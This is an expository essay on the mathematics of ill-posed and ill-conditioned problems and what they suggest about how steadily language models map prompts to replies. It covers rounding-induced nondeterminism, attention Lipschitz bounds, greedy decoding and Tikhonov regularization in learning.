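# Are Learned Behaviors Well-Posed Functions of Their Inputs? The Mathematics of Ill-Posed Problems and AI Safety

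## What it means for a problem to be well-posed

A mathematical problem is well-posed when a solution exists, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change it only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard formulated the conditions in the early twentieth century for the equations of physics. Engineers now use the distinction to judge what a scanner can recover from its readings, and *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) applies it to economics and anthropology.

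Well-posedness matters for artificial intelligence because a trained model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a rule that turns data into answers. People who rely on such a model tend to assume that it will treat nearly identical requests in nearly identical ways. That assumption matters most for safety behaviors, such as refusing to help with a crime. No established literature connects the theory of ill-posed problems to AI safety, and most of the theorems concern systems much simpler than a language model, so they apply to language models only by analogy.

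### Hadamard's three conditions

Existence fails when no solution fits the data. For example, two noisy measurements of the same sum can give 2 and 3, but no pair of numbers adds up to both. Uniqueness fails when several solutions fit equally well, as when a blurred photograph of a newspaper is compatible with many texts. TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness*, a teaching chapter on imaging, explains that this happens because an instrument does not respond to detail finer than its resolution.

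Continuity, which many textbooks call stability, means that for any tolerance on the answer, some limit on the error in the data will keep the answer within that tolerance. Calculating a car's speed from a record of its position fails this condition. If the record contains an added ripple of one millimetre either way that repeats ten thousand times a second, the calculated speed swings by more than 60 metres per second in each direction. A smaller but faster ripple can cause an even larger error, so no degree of accuracy in the positions is enough. *Ill-posed problems*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists the differentiation of approximately known functions among its unstable examples.

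*Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory* (Park, 2026) reports that Hadamard understood the mathematics of chaos, in which differences too small to observe grow into large ones, but denied that it had physical significance. He also held that any problem corresponding to a physical one must be well-posed, which, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes, made the study of ill-posed problems look pointless. This view proved too strict, because many useful problems are ill-posed. TU Berlin credits Andrey Tikhonov with the first systematic theory for solving ill-posed problems, developed between the 1940s and the 1960s.

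Many ill-posed problems are inverse problems, in which one tries to recover a cause from its observed effect. The forward map takes the cause to the observation. Siltanen (2014), in lectures at the University of Helsinki, writes this relationship as m = F(x) + ε, where x is the unknown cause, F the forward map, ε the noise and m the measurement. Harrach (2015), in *Introduction to Inverse Problems*, uses image blurring as an example of a forward problem and unblurring as its inverse.

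The forward process often smooths out detail, which makes it hard to work backward. Notes from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering give the example of a metal bar whose temperature profile starts with a sharp kink. Conduction smooths the kink away almost at once. Different starting profiles therefore become nearly alike, and recovering the original one depends on differences that may be too small to measure.

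### Ill-conditioned is not the same as ill-posed

Take two equations:

x + y = 2
x + 1.001y = 2

Subtracting the top equation from the bottom one leaves 0.001y = 0, so y = 0 and x = 2. If the last number changes from 2 to 2.001, the subtraction leaves 0.001y = 0.001, so y = 1 and x = 1. On a graph, the equations are two lines that cross at a very shallow angle, so shifting one line slightly moves the crossing point a long way.

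If b₁ and b₂ are the two numbers on the right, the general solution is x = 1001b₁ − 1000b₂ and y = −1000b₁ + 1000b₂. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For this solution, measured with ordinary straight-line distance, it is about 2,000.

The condition number does the same for relative changes, so it doesn't depend on the units. Moler (2017), in *What is the Condition Number of a Matrix?*, defines it as the most that the coefficient matrix can stretch a vector, divided by the least. The matrix here has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001). Because it is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, those two stretching factors are its eigenvalues, which add up to the trace, 2.001, and multiply to the determinant, 0.001. They are therefore about 2.0005 and 0.0005, which gives a condition number of about 4,000. Changing 2 to 2.001 moved the right-hand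 side by 0.035 percent and the solution by 71 percent, a magnification of 2,000, about half the maximum set by the condition number.

The problem is still well-posed. It has exactly one solution for every pair of numbers on the right-hand side, and Li proves that any square linear system with a nonzero determinant meets all three of Hadamard's conditions. Knowing the right-hand side to within 0.000005 is enough to determine the solution to within 0.01. But the problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that the solution depends continuously on the data but small changes in the data can produce much larger changes in the solution.

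If 1.001 is replaced with 1, however, the lines become parallel. With 2 and 2 on the right, they coincide and every point on the line is a solution. With 2 and 2.001, they never meet and there is no solution. The problem is ill-posed in both cases, and greater precision doesn't help. Ill-conditioned problems are close to ill-posed ones, and Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, explains how close. For matrix inversion, 1 divided by the condition number is the smallest relative change to the matrix that would leave it without an inverse, so a change of one part in 4,000 is enough to make a system with a condition number of 4,000 ill-posed. The computing time gives no warning, since, as Moler remarks, a computer solves ill-conditioned equations just as fast as well-conditioned ones.

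Not every source strictly separates ill-conditioned problems from ill-posed ones. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics counts ill-conditioned linear systems as ill-posed, and *Condition Numbers*, a handout from the University of Arkansas, describes a continuum whose far end is the evaluation of a function at a point where it jumps. This looser usage has some merit, because the two can look the same at any realistic level of noise. Regularization, an added preference for small or smooth solutions, also helps with both, and in the example it would give nearly (1, 1) for either right-hand side. The strict distinction is still worth keeping because better data can cure ill-conditioning, at least in principle, while nothing short of perfect data is enough at a true jump.

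A wrong answer may also come from the method rather than the problem. UT Austin's *Conditioning versus stability* treats conditioning as a property of the problem and stability as a property of the implementation. When a language model's answers change suddenly, the cause may likewise be the task or the model, and we have to ask which.

### Two maps: training and prompting

Machine learning involves two maps, and a result about one may imply nothing about the other. The training map takes training data to a model. The prompt map takes a prompt to a finished model's behavior, such as an answer, a refusal or a command to another program. De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005) make the same distinction for simpler systems in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*. Their learning algorithm maps a training set to an estimator, which is itself a function that returns a number for each new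 input.

For language models, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) holds the trained parameters fixed to isolate the prompt map, which takes a complete prompt to a set of probabilities over possible replies. The model assigns one such set to every prompt it can accept, so existence and uniqueness hold almost by construction, and only continuity is in doubt.

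*TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses "ill-posed" in a different sense, for ambiguous, underspecified or contradictory questions, which have no valid answer or several. A model could respond steadily to such questions and erratically to clear ones.

The two equations show how the training map can be very sensitive to its data while the prompt map is not very sensitive to its input. Let x and y be the weights of a tiny model that predicts a number from two inputs, u and v, by the formula xu + yv. The equations are then two training examples, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) and the label 2 for both. Raising the second label by 0.001 changes the trained model from 2u to u + v. The two models' predictions differ by at most 0.001 on the training inputs, but on the inputs (0, 1) one predicts 0 and the other 1. Each model still changes gradually with its inputs, with a Lipschitz constant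 of at most 2. Without the second example, the training map is ill-posed because any two weights that add up to 2 will fit, but every model it might produce is still continuous.

The training map can also be steady when the prompt map is not. Suppose a filter flags every message longer than the average message in its training set. With a thousand training messages, adding ten characters to one of them moves the cutoff by only a hundredth of a character, so the training map is steady. But the prompt map jumps at the cutoff, where one more character can change whether the filter flags a message. Disagreement between two separately trained models therefore doesn't prove that either is erratic, and a reliable training procedure doesn't guarantee steady behavior.

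### What counts as a small change

An on-distribution input is one of the kind a system receives in ordinary use. This excludes adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters on purpose to make a model fail. A valid change is a change from one on-distribution input to another that should leave the right behavior the same or nearly so. For example, a user might ask a chatbot "How much ibuprofen can an adult take in a day?" or "What's the most ibuprofen an adult can take in one day?" Both questions have the same right answer, so if the chatbot gives a different dose for the second, the difference comes from the model. Replacing "an adult" with "a toddler" is not a valid change, because it changes the right answer, and the replies should differ because of the task itself.

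*When Stability Fails* (2026) measured how language models selected genes from a table of gene activity. Two similarly worded prompts led to different selections from the same borderline genes. Each prompt gave highly stable results when repeated, so chance variation between runs is a poor explanation. But the prompts also differed slightly in emphasis, and the models may have been following a real difference in the instructions. Whether the selections should have changed is a matter of judgment that the measurement alone cannot settle.

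Behind that judgment lies a choice of distance. The formal definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics never calls a problem well-posed without qualification, only well-posed for a given way of measuring distance between data and a given way of measuring distance between solutions. For prompts there are at least three candidates:

- *Characters.* One can count the single-character edits that turn one prompt into another. "Take it with food" and "take it without food" are three edits apart and give opposite advice, while the two questions about ibuprofen are much further apart and ask the same thing. Since different prompts are always at least one edit apart, every possible rule is continuous under this distance, and only the size of the change per edit is informative.
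- *Embeddings.* An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model, and texts with similar uses tend to have similar lists. Distances between embeddings are easy to calculate, but they carry over the model's mistakes. If a model represents two paraphrases very differently, a jump between them will look like a reasonable response to a large change.
- *Meaning.* This is the distance that users care about, and nobody has an exact instrument for it. One workable substitute is to keep the facts fixed and vary only their presentation, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* does by inserting the same evidence into prompts under different rules.

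Choosing a convenient distance can formally remove the difficulty. If the distance between two records of a car's position also includes the difference in speed, the millimetre ripple becomes a huge change and calculating speed becomes stable. But Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, observes that restoring stability requires a new notion of nearness, which measurement errors often rule out. In the car example, the instrument's errors are still small in position and large in speed. Similarly, if we declared two prompts far apart whenever a model treated them differently, any model would be continuous and we would learn nothing about it. The distance has to come from the ways people actually vary their requests, and someone has to fix it before looking at the model's replies.

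When a safety-relevant behavior jumps between two ordinary inputs, we want to know what caused the jump and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The model's computation may magnify a small difference in the text. Training may have left the behavior undetermined at that input, so that an equally good training run would have produced a different one. The right response may depend on a fact about the user that the prompt barely shows, or the model may have to turn a smoothly varying score into a yes or a no. These causes can occur together and may look identical from the outside, but they need different remedies, and some are much easier to detect in advance than others.

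## Is a language model's output a continuous function of its input?

In exact arithmetic, most language models assign probabilities to the next word that change continuously with the numbers representing the prompt. The finished reply can change abruptly, because the software picks one word at a time, and a tiny change in those numbers can switch its choice between two words with nearly equal probabilities. Computers also round their calculations, and the rounding can vary between runs, so even an identical prompt can lead to different replies.

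### From prompt to reply

A program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's numbers separately. From the final numbers for the last token, the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

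A language model computes probabilities from embeddings using additions, multiplications and continuous functions such as exponentials, so the whole calculation is continuous. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to treat a model as a smooth map from the embeddings of a message to the probabilities of the next token. Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, are an exception. They send each token through only the few sub-networks that score highest for it. When two sub-networks nearly tie for the last place, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other, and the output can jump even in exact arithmetic.

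### One prompt, several replies

A language model's output always exists, but it doesn't seem to be unique, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Most of this variation is deliberate. The software usually divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. A low temperature favors the most probable tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

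A language model that draws its replies at random is still a function, because each prompt determines one probability distribution over replies. For example, a prompt might lead to "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent of the time, and those probabilities stay the same whichever reply is drawn. This is also true of long replies, because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Hadamard's conditions can therefore apply to the distribution over replies even when they fail for the single reply a user sees.

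Language models often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which ought to remove the randomness. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

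The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits will add 4 to 1,000 and get 1,000 again, so adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers, and the fastest order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. As Thinking Machines Lab explains, this number, called the batch size, varies with traffic, so one user's requests can change the last digits of another user's calculation.

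The output can also depend on the hardware. A single graphics chip typically repeats the same calculation exactly, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different generations of chips may add numbers in different orders and round intermediate results differently. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) therefore treats one set of trained weights as several slightly different models, depending on which program runs it.

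Engineers can restore uniqueness by fixing the order of addition regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. But requiring reproducible answers slows the server. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a server handling 11 requests slowed from 931 tokens a second to 415 when just one of them required a reproducible answer. *IsoMoE* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for serving models, reduces speed by up to 52 percent. The standard modes of SGLang and vLLM, another such program, can still give outputs that depend on the batch, as *CoRun* (2026) notes.

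So for a user of an ordinary service, the reply at temperature zero is a function of the prompt, the hardware and the batch, and the user can't see the last two. If the hardware and batch vary in a regular way, the prompt still has a single distribution over replies, as in the Feynman test, where about 99 percent of replies contained "Queens".

### How steeply attention can respond

Continuity is trivial for discrete strings, so one way to make the question meaningful is to let the embeddings vary freely. The vocabulary has only finitely many embeddings, but the layers accept any numbers in their place, so one can ask how fast the output changes as those numbers change.

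Attention is the most closely studied step. It replaces each token's numbers with a weighted average over the tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values t, R and −R. Attention replaces t with an average in which each token's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of t times that token's value. At t = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. If t rises slightly, weight moves from −R to R, and the average rises at a rate of (2R² + 1)/3, so it changes faster when the other two tokens are further apart. The rate is 67 when R is 10 and 6,667 when R is 100.

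*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. It is still continuous, just as x² is continuous although its slope has no upper limit.

In practice the inputs are not arbitrarily large, because a normalization step rescales each token's numbers before attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove a bound for this case. In chatbots, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. For n tokens whose vectors have length at most R, the Lipschitz constant of one such attention unit is then at most

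√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n),

where ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are the most that the unit's two learned matrices can stretch a vector. For a given R, this grows like the square root of the length, so a prompt four times as long can be about twice as sensitive. The square root has a simple source. If most tokens attend mainly to one token, a change in that token moves all their outputs together, and n equal movements amount to √n times one movement in straight-line distance.

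Castin and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In BERT, an older language model, and in a version of GPT-2 with random weights, sensitivity grew roughly like the fourth root of passage length, so a passage had to be 16 times longer for the sensitivity to double. Sensitivity grew at the square-root rate on inputs that the researchers built to be difficult. In the trained version of GPT-2, it could grow even faster, apparently because longer passages had larger vectors, which increases R in the formula as well as n.

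These theorems apply to real components of language models, but only one layer at a time. In general, we know only that the Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. If each of 28 layers could triple a change in its input, that product would be about 23 trillion. This bound rules out jumps, but it allows changes so steep that a user could not tell them from jumps. We can find out how steep the function is on the inputs people use only by measuring it.

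### Inputs between tokens

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested how trained models respond to inputs that no text could produce. In one experiment, they gave tokens a fractional "duration" by multiplying each token's weight in the attention average by a number other than 1. They gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, a sentence made up of the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned. As they reduced the four tokens' total duration from 4 to 1, the model's favored answer changed from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1, and the probabilities shifted smoothly from each number to the next.

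Across 200 counting tasks of this kind, the models gave on average nearly three times as many distinct answers as they would have if only the number of tokens mattered. Marro and colleagues also fed models embeddings partway between those of two tokens, and found that the models treated these as having meanings of their own.

Training never included half an apple, so it didn't force the models to behave sensibly on such an input. The results suggest that the learned function is fairly smooth even between real prompts. They provide less evidence about on-distribution inputs, because a user can't send half a token. Two real prompts may also be far enough apart for a smooth function to change completely between them, as the answer did between one apple and four.

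### What rounding does at very small scales

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied the opposite extreme, where changes are so small that rounding errors are comparable in size. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) on prompts from TruthfulQA (general-knowledge questions) and AdvBench (harmful requests). They shifted a prompt's embedding by a tiny amount in a chosen direction, then divided the change in the last layer's output by the change in input.

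They describe three regimes. When the shift in the input is below a threshold that depends on the input, rounding erases it and the output stays identical to the last bit. Shifts above the threshold enter a chaotic regime, where they push some number to the next value the computer can represent, and the resulting rounding errors grow through the layers. The output then changes by about the same amount whatever the direction of the shift. For larger shifts, such as 0.1, the real effect of the shift outweighs the rounding, and the direction matters again as calculus predicts.

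The table shows results with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. "Instability" is the change in output between two neighboring steps divided by the step size. "Lead" is the difference between the two highest logits.

| Model and prompts | Median instability | Mean instability | Largest change in output | Lead of top token (mean / lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 | 0.535 / 0.504 |
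| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 | 0.618 / 0.618 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 | 0.977 / 0.977 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 | 0.620 / 0.620 |

The median slope is zero and the mean is in the millions because most steps in the input don't change the output, while a few make it jump. These jumps are small, but the researchers divide them by a far smaller step. For example, a change of 0.0001 over a step of 0.000000000001 gives a slope of 100 million. In three of the four rows, the top token's lead changed by less than a thousandth, so for these prompts the instability was far too small to change the model's choice.

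To test whether a tiny change in the input could ever change the model's top token, the researchers constructed a near-tie. They took the prompt "The capital of France is", which should have one clear top token, and altered its embedding until the top two tokens were almost exactly tied. They then recorded the top token at each point on a grid around the tie, with points spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The top token differed in 16.14 percent of neighboring pairs in one plane, and in 16.29 and 15.42 percent in two others. A single straight boundary across a grid of that size would separate less than 1 percent of neighboring pairs. The map instead had roughly 800 separate regions, in a pattern like television static.

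The 16 percent figure was measured around a constructed tie, so it is not the rate at which models change their answers to ordinary prompts. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains many failures in systems where several AI agents work together, but their experiments included no agents.

Another of their results indicates that the roughness comes from the arithmetic rather than from what the model has learned. In the most sensitive direction for the same prompt, the model should magnify a small shift about 615 times. A single measurement gave more than 900, but when the researchers added tiny random shifts and averaged 100 measurements, the estimate was close to 600. Higher precision also reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The chaotic regime moved to much smaller shifts with 64-bit numbers and to larger ones with 16-bit numbers.

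### The size of ordinary edits

Changing a word moves an embedding much further than the 10⁻⁸ or so that the grid covered. At this larger scale, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) report in *Entropy-informed Decoding* that minor edits and paraphrases change next-token probabilities only modestly. Their evidence is indirect, because they randomly shifted the embeddings of 100 prompts in one 3-billion-parameter model and did not edit any text. When a shift changed the next-token probabilities, the log-probability of the model's original continuation usually changed little. The average slope was about 0.04, and the 95th percentile of the individual ratios was about 1.5.

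Cavanagh and colleagues tested real changes of wording. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, made 50 versions of each by replacing a single token, and compared the next-token probabilities in two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2-small. Replacing function words, such as prepositions, disrupted the output most. Some of these replacements would not be valid changes because they alter the request, as when a customer asks to move money "from" an account instead of "to" it.

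The researchers compared pairs of versions of the same message and found that the distance between their embeddings was a poor guide to the difference in output. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.21, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in exactly the same order. The researchers then calculated how fast the model's output changes at points along the straight line between the two prompts, and added up the results. The total had a correlation of 0.84 with the difference in output. The total could only track the difference this well if the function were reasonably smooth at the scale of an edit to a word or two, unlike a function in the chaotic regime. But the calculation would take too much compute for the largest models, and nobody has checked whether the result holds for them.

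Larger edits have larger effects on average. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that the answers to a prompt and to its paraphrase agreed less as the share of changed tokens rose. The average can change gradually even when individual outputs change abruptly, as happens with greedy decoding.

### Why picking the top token creates a jump

Suppose only two tokens are in contention and the first has a logit 0.1 higher than the second. At temperature 1, the first token's probability is 52.5 percent. If a small edit to the input makes its logit 0.1 lower than the second's instead, the probability drops to 47.5 percent, which few users would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the same edit takes the probability from 99.995 percent to 0.005 percent. At temperature zero, the probability goes from 100 percent to 0, and even a change of a billionth in the difference between the logits would have this effect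 if it reversed which token leads.

Wu and Xu prove that, for any number of tokens, if no logit changes by more than δ, then the probability of any token or set of tokens changes by at most δ/(2T), where T is the temperature. The bound applies to actual language models because it relies only on the softmax function. The next-token distribution is therefore a Lipschitz function of the logits with a constant of 1/(2T), which is 0.5 at temperature 1 and grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Random sampling thus keeps the distribution of replies continuous, even though it makes single replies unpredictable.

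Greedy decoding still gives the same token after a small change in the logits if the top token has a clear lead. If every logit moves by at most δ, the gap between two of them shrinks by at most 2δ, so a token that leads by more than that stays on top. Wu and Xu tested how often the first token of a reply changes by running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 TruthfulQA questions. Running each prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the first token for 1.0 percent of prompts, and switching to a version of attention that rounds more of its intermediate results changed it for 8.0 percent. The changes were concentrated among prompts where the top two tokens were nearly tied. They note that prompts near the boundary between an answer and a refusal are vulnerable in the same way.

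*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a natural tie. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same prompt under different conditions, "know" had 46.64 percent and "have" had 46.65 percent. The probabilities moved by only about three percentage points, but the two replies diverged.

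### How one token redirects a long reply

Each token the software picks becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so a tiny rounding error that changes one token can also change the rest of the reply. Gond and colleagues measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by running 350 user requests one at a time, running them again in batches of varying size, and comparing the 512-token replies. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched exactly, and some replies matched to the end. But after the first difference, most replies had hardly any further stretches of matching tokens.

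Small errors are therefore more likely to change a long reply than a short one. If each token had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a reply of 512 tokens would stay the same about 60 percent of the time, and a reply of 10,000 tokens almost never would. Reasoning models are especially likely to be affected because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on mathematics problems with greedy decoding, under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The replies diverged at some point on more than 90 percent of the problems with 16-bit numbers, but on only 2.2 percent with 32-bit numbers.

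Sampling avoids a jump at each token, but small shifts in probability can still add up. The distributions over whole replies can differ by as much as the sum of the differences at each token. If every token's probabilities shift by at most 0.05 percentage points, the probability of some kind of 1,000-token reply could shift by 50 percentage points in the worst case, where the shifts consistently push in the same direction.

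Answers that differ in wording often agree in substance. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. In other cases the answer itself changes. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 settings. The length of its replies to a given problem varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both figures fell to zero.

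Yuan and colleagues repeated the competition with random sampling, still using 16-bit numbers, and averaged the results of many attempts at each problem. The standard deviation across six settings was 1.7 percentage points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 with 64. More precise arithmetic no longer gave a clear advantage, which suggests that most of the remaining variation came from the random draws. The model's average performance was far steadier than its individual answers, but a person who asks a question once sees only one answer.

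## Learning from examples as an ill-posed problem

A finite set of examples never determines a function on its own. Suppose a model learns the safe dose of a drug from the safe doses for people who weigh 50, 60 and 70 kilograms. A straight line may pass through all three points, but so does a curve that follows the line at those weights and rises far above it at 65. Both fit the data, so the solution is not unique. More examples narrow the gaps without closing them. A learning algorithm therefore needs some way to choose among the functions that fit, and that choice determines what the model does between the examples.

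### The inverse problem behind learning

De Vito and colleagues worked out the link to inverse problems for one family of algorithms. In their setting, inputs x and labels y come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. The same input can come with different labels, as when two people rate the same reply differently. The regression function g gives the average label for each input. If we measure error by squared differences, g is the best predictor. The expected error of any other function f is its average squared distance from g, plus an amount that no function can remove.

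The algorithm searches a collection of functions, H, built from a kernel. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity between two inputs, and H consists of weighted sums of these similarities and their limits. Each function f in H has a norm ‖f‖, which roughly measures how sharply f varies.

The forward map A takes each function f in H to itself, so (Af)(x) = f(x). It changes only how the function's size is measured, from its norm in H to its root-mean-square value over the inputs that actually occur. The inverse problem is to find the function f in H that satisfies Af = g, where g is the regression function.

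This problem is ill-posed, though it sounds trivial. *Optimal Rates for Regularization of Statistical Inverse Learning Problems* (Blanchard and Mücke, 2016) describes, among other spaces, one containing functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that vanish at both ends, with the root-mean-square slope as its norm. The ripple √2·sin(2πkx), an example from *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025), has a root-mean-square size of 1 and a norm of 2πk in this space. If k is 1,000, adding a hundredth of this ripple to g changes the data by 0.01 but the solution by about 63. Continuity therefore fails, as it does when calculating a car's speed from its position. Existence can also fail, because g may not belong to H.

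### Sampling as noise

A learning algorithm has no access to g, only to ℓ examples that give noisy labels at a limited number of inputs. De Vito and colleagues treat these limitations as noise in an inverse problem. One noise term measures the error in the data as the algorithm uses them, and another measures how poorly the sampled inputs represent the full distribution. They prove that, with high probability, neither term exceeds a bound about proportional to 1/√ℓ, so quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves the bound.

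Regularized least squares, a standard learning algorithm, picks the function in H that minimizes

(1/ℓ) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

Regularized least squares learns a function by minimizing the average squared error on the examples plus a penalty whose strength is λ. For an inverse problem with noisy data gδ, Tikhonov's method minimizes ‖Af − gδ‖² + λ‖f‖². De Vito and colleagues show that the two procedures are the same once the sampled examples replace the exact forward map and data. For any positive λ there is exactly one minimizer, and it depends continuously on the labels, so the regularized problem is well-posed. In *On the Connection Between Supervised Learning and Linear Inverse Problems*, Guastavino and Benvenuto (2018) later proved that a broad class of linear inverse problems can, conversely, be translated into approximation problems in a kernel space.

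A penalty that is too weak lets sampling noise distort the answer, while one that is too strong pulls the answer away from g. De Vito and colleagues prove that the prediction error approaches the best that H allows if λ falls toward zero more slowly than 1/√ℓ as the number of examples ℓ grows.

### A small average error can hide a large local one

This guarantee concerns the average prediction error. De Vito and colleagues point out that it is weaker than the usual goal for inverse problems, which is to recover the function itself with a small error in the norm of H. A model that is wrong by 1 on one input in 10,000 and right on the rest has an average squared error of only 0.0001. A small error in the norm of H would rule out such a model, because the error at any single input is at most the norm of the error times a constant that depends on the kernel.

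Recovering the function also takes much more data than predicting its values well. Blanchard and Mücke give the best possible convergence rates for both, which depend on how smooth the true function is and how quickly the kernel's sensitivity to fine detail falls off. For moderate values of both (r = 1/2 and b = 2 in their notation), halving the prediction error takes about 6 times as many examples, while halving the error in the norm takes 32 times as many. The gap widens for rougher functions, and the rate for the norm error approaches zero while the rate for prediction error does not.

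When a developer tests a chatbot on a large sample of ordinary requests and reports the share it handled properly, that share is an average of the weaker kind. It can be high even if the chatbot behaves very badly on a small group of requests.

### What the penalty keeps and what it removes

Tikhonov's solution has an explicit formula,

f = (A\*A + λI)⁻¹A\*gδ,

where A\* is the adjoint of A (for a table of real numbers, its transpose) and I is the identity. Its effect is easiest to see one direction at a time. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts along certain perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values, s. To undo the stretching, one divides by s, which greatly magnifies any error in a direction where s is tiny. Tikhonov's formula multiplies each component of that unregularized solution by the filter factor

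s²/(s² + λ).

The factor is close to 1 where s² is much larger than λ, and close to 0 where it is much smaller.

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2, treated earlier as training examples for a model xu + yv, have singular values of about 2.0005 and 0.0005. The larger value corresponds to x and y rising together, and the smaller to x rising while y falls. The examples contain almost no information about changes in the second direction. The table shows the trained weights (x, y) for three penalties, before and after the second label rises by 0.001. For simplicity, λ here multiplies a penalty added to the sum of the squared errors instead of their average.

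| λ | Share of weak direction kept | Weights, labels 2 and 2 | Weights, labels 2 and 2.001 | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| 0.0000001 | 71% | (1.71, 0.29) | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.025% | (0.9995, 0.9995) | (0.9995, 1.0000) | 0.0005 |

The strongest penalty makes training very steady by discarding the difference between u and v. If the true rule is 2u, the model still fits both training examples to within about 0.001, but it predicts about 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the right answers are 2 and 0.

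Better data can remove this dilemma. Adding one example with the input (0, 1) raises the smaller s² from 0.00000025 to 0.44, and with the same penalty of 0.001, the fit then keeps 99.8 percent of what used to be the weak direction. Extra copies of the original two examples would help far less, and they would not help at all in De Vito and colleagues' version, which averages the errors.

An error in the training labels along a weak direction can also make the finished model very sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose the second label is wrong by 0.1, so the labels are 2 and 2.1. Without a penalty, the weights become −98 and 100, and the model returns −2.9 for the input (1.05, 1) but 7 for the nearby input (1, 1.05). With λ = 0.001, it returns about 2.10 for both.

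### From the training penalty to steadiness across inputs

In a kernel space this connection is a theorem. Let Kₓ be the function that gives every input's similarity to x. Each function in H satisfies f(x) = ⟨f, Kₓ⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product of H. Subtracting the same equation for another input gives

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, Kₓ − Kₓ′⟩.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so

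|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · d(x, x′),

where d(x, x′) = √(K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′)) is the kernel distance between the inputs. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives this proof and describes the result as folklore.

The penalty limits ‖f‖. If all labels lie between −M and M, the function that is zero everywhere has an average squared error of at most M² and no penalty. The trained function minimizes the total, so its own penalty, λ‖f‖², can't exceed M². Its norm is therefore at most M/√λ, and

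|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (M/√λ) · d(x, x′).

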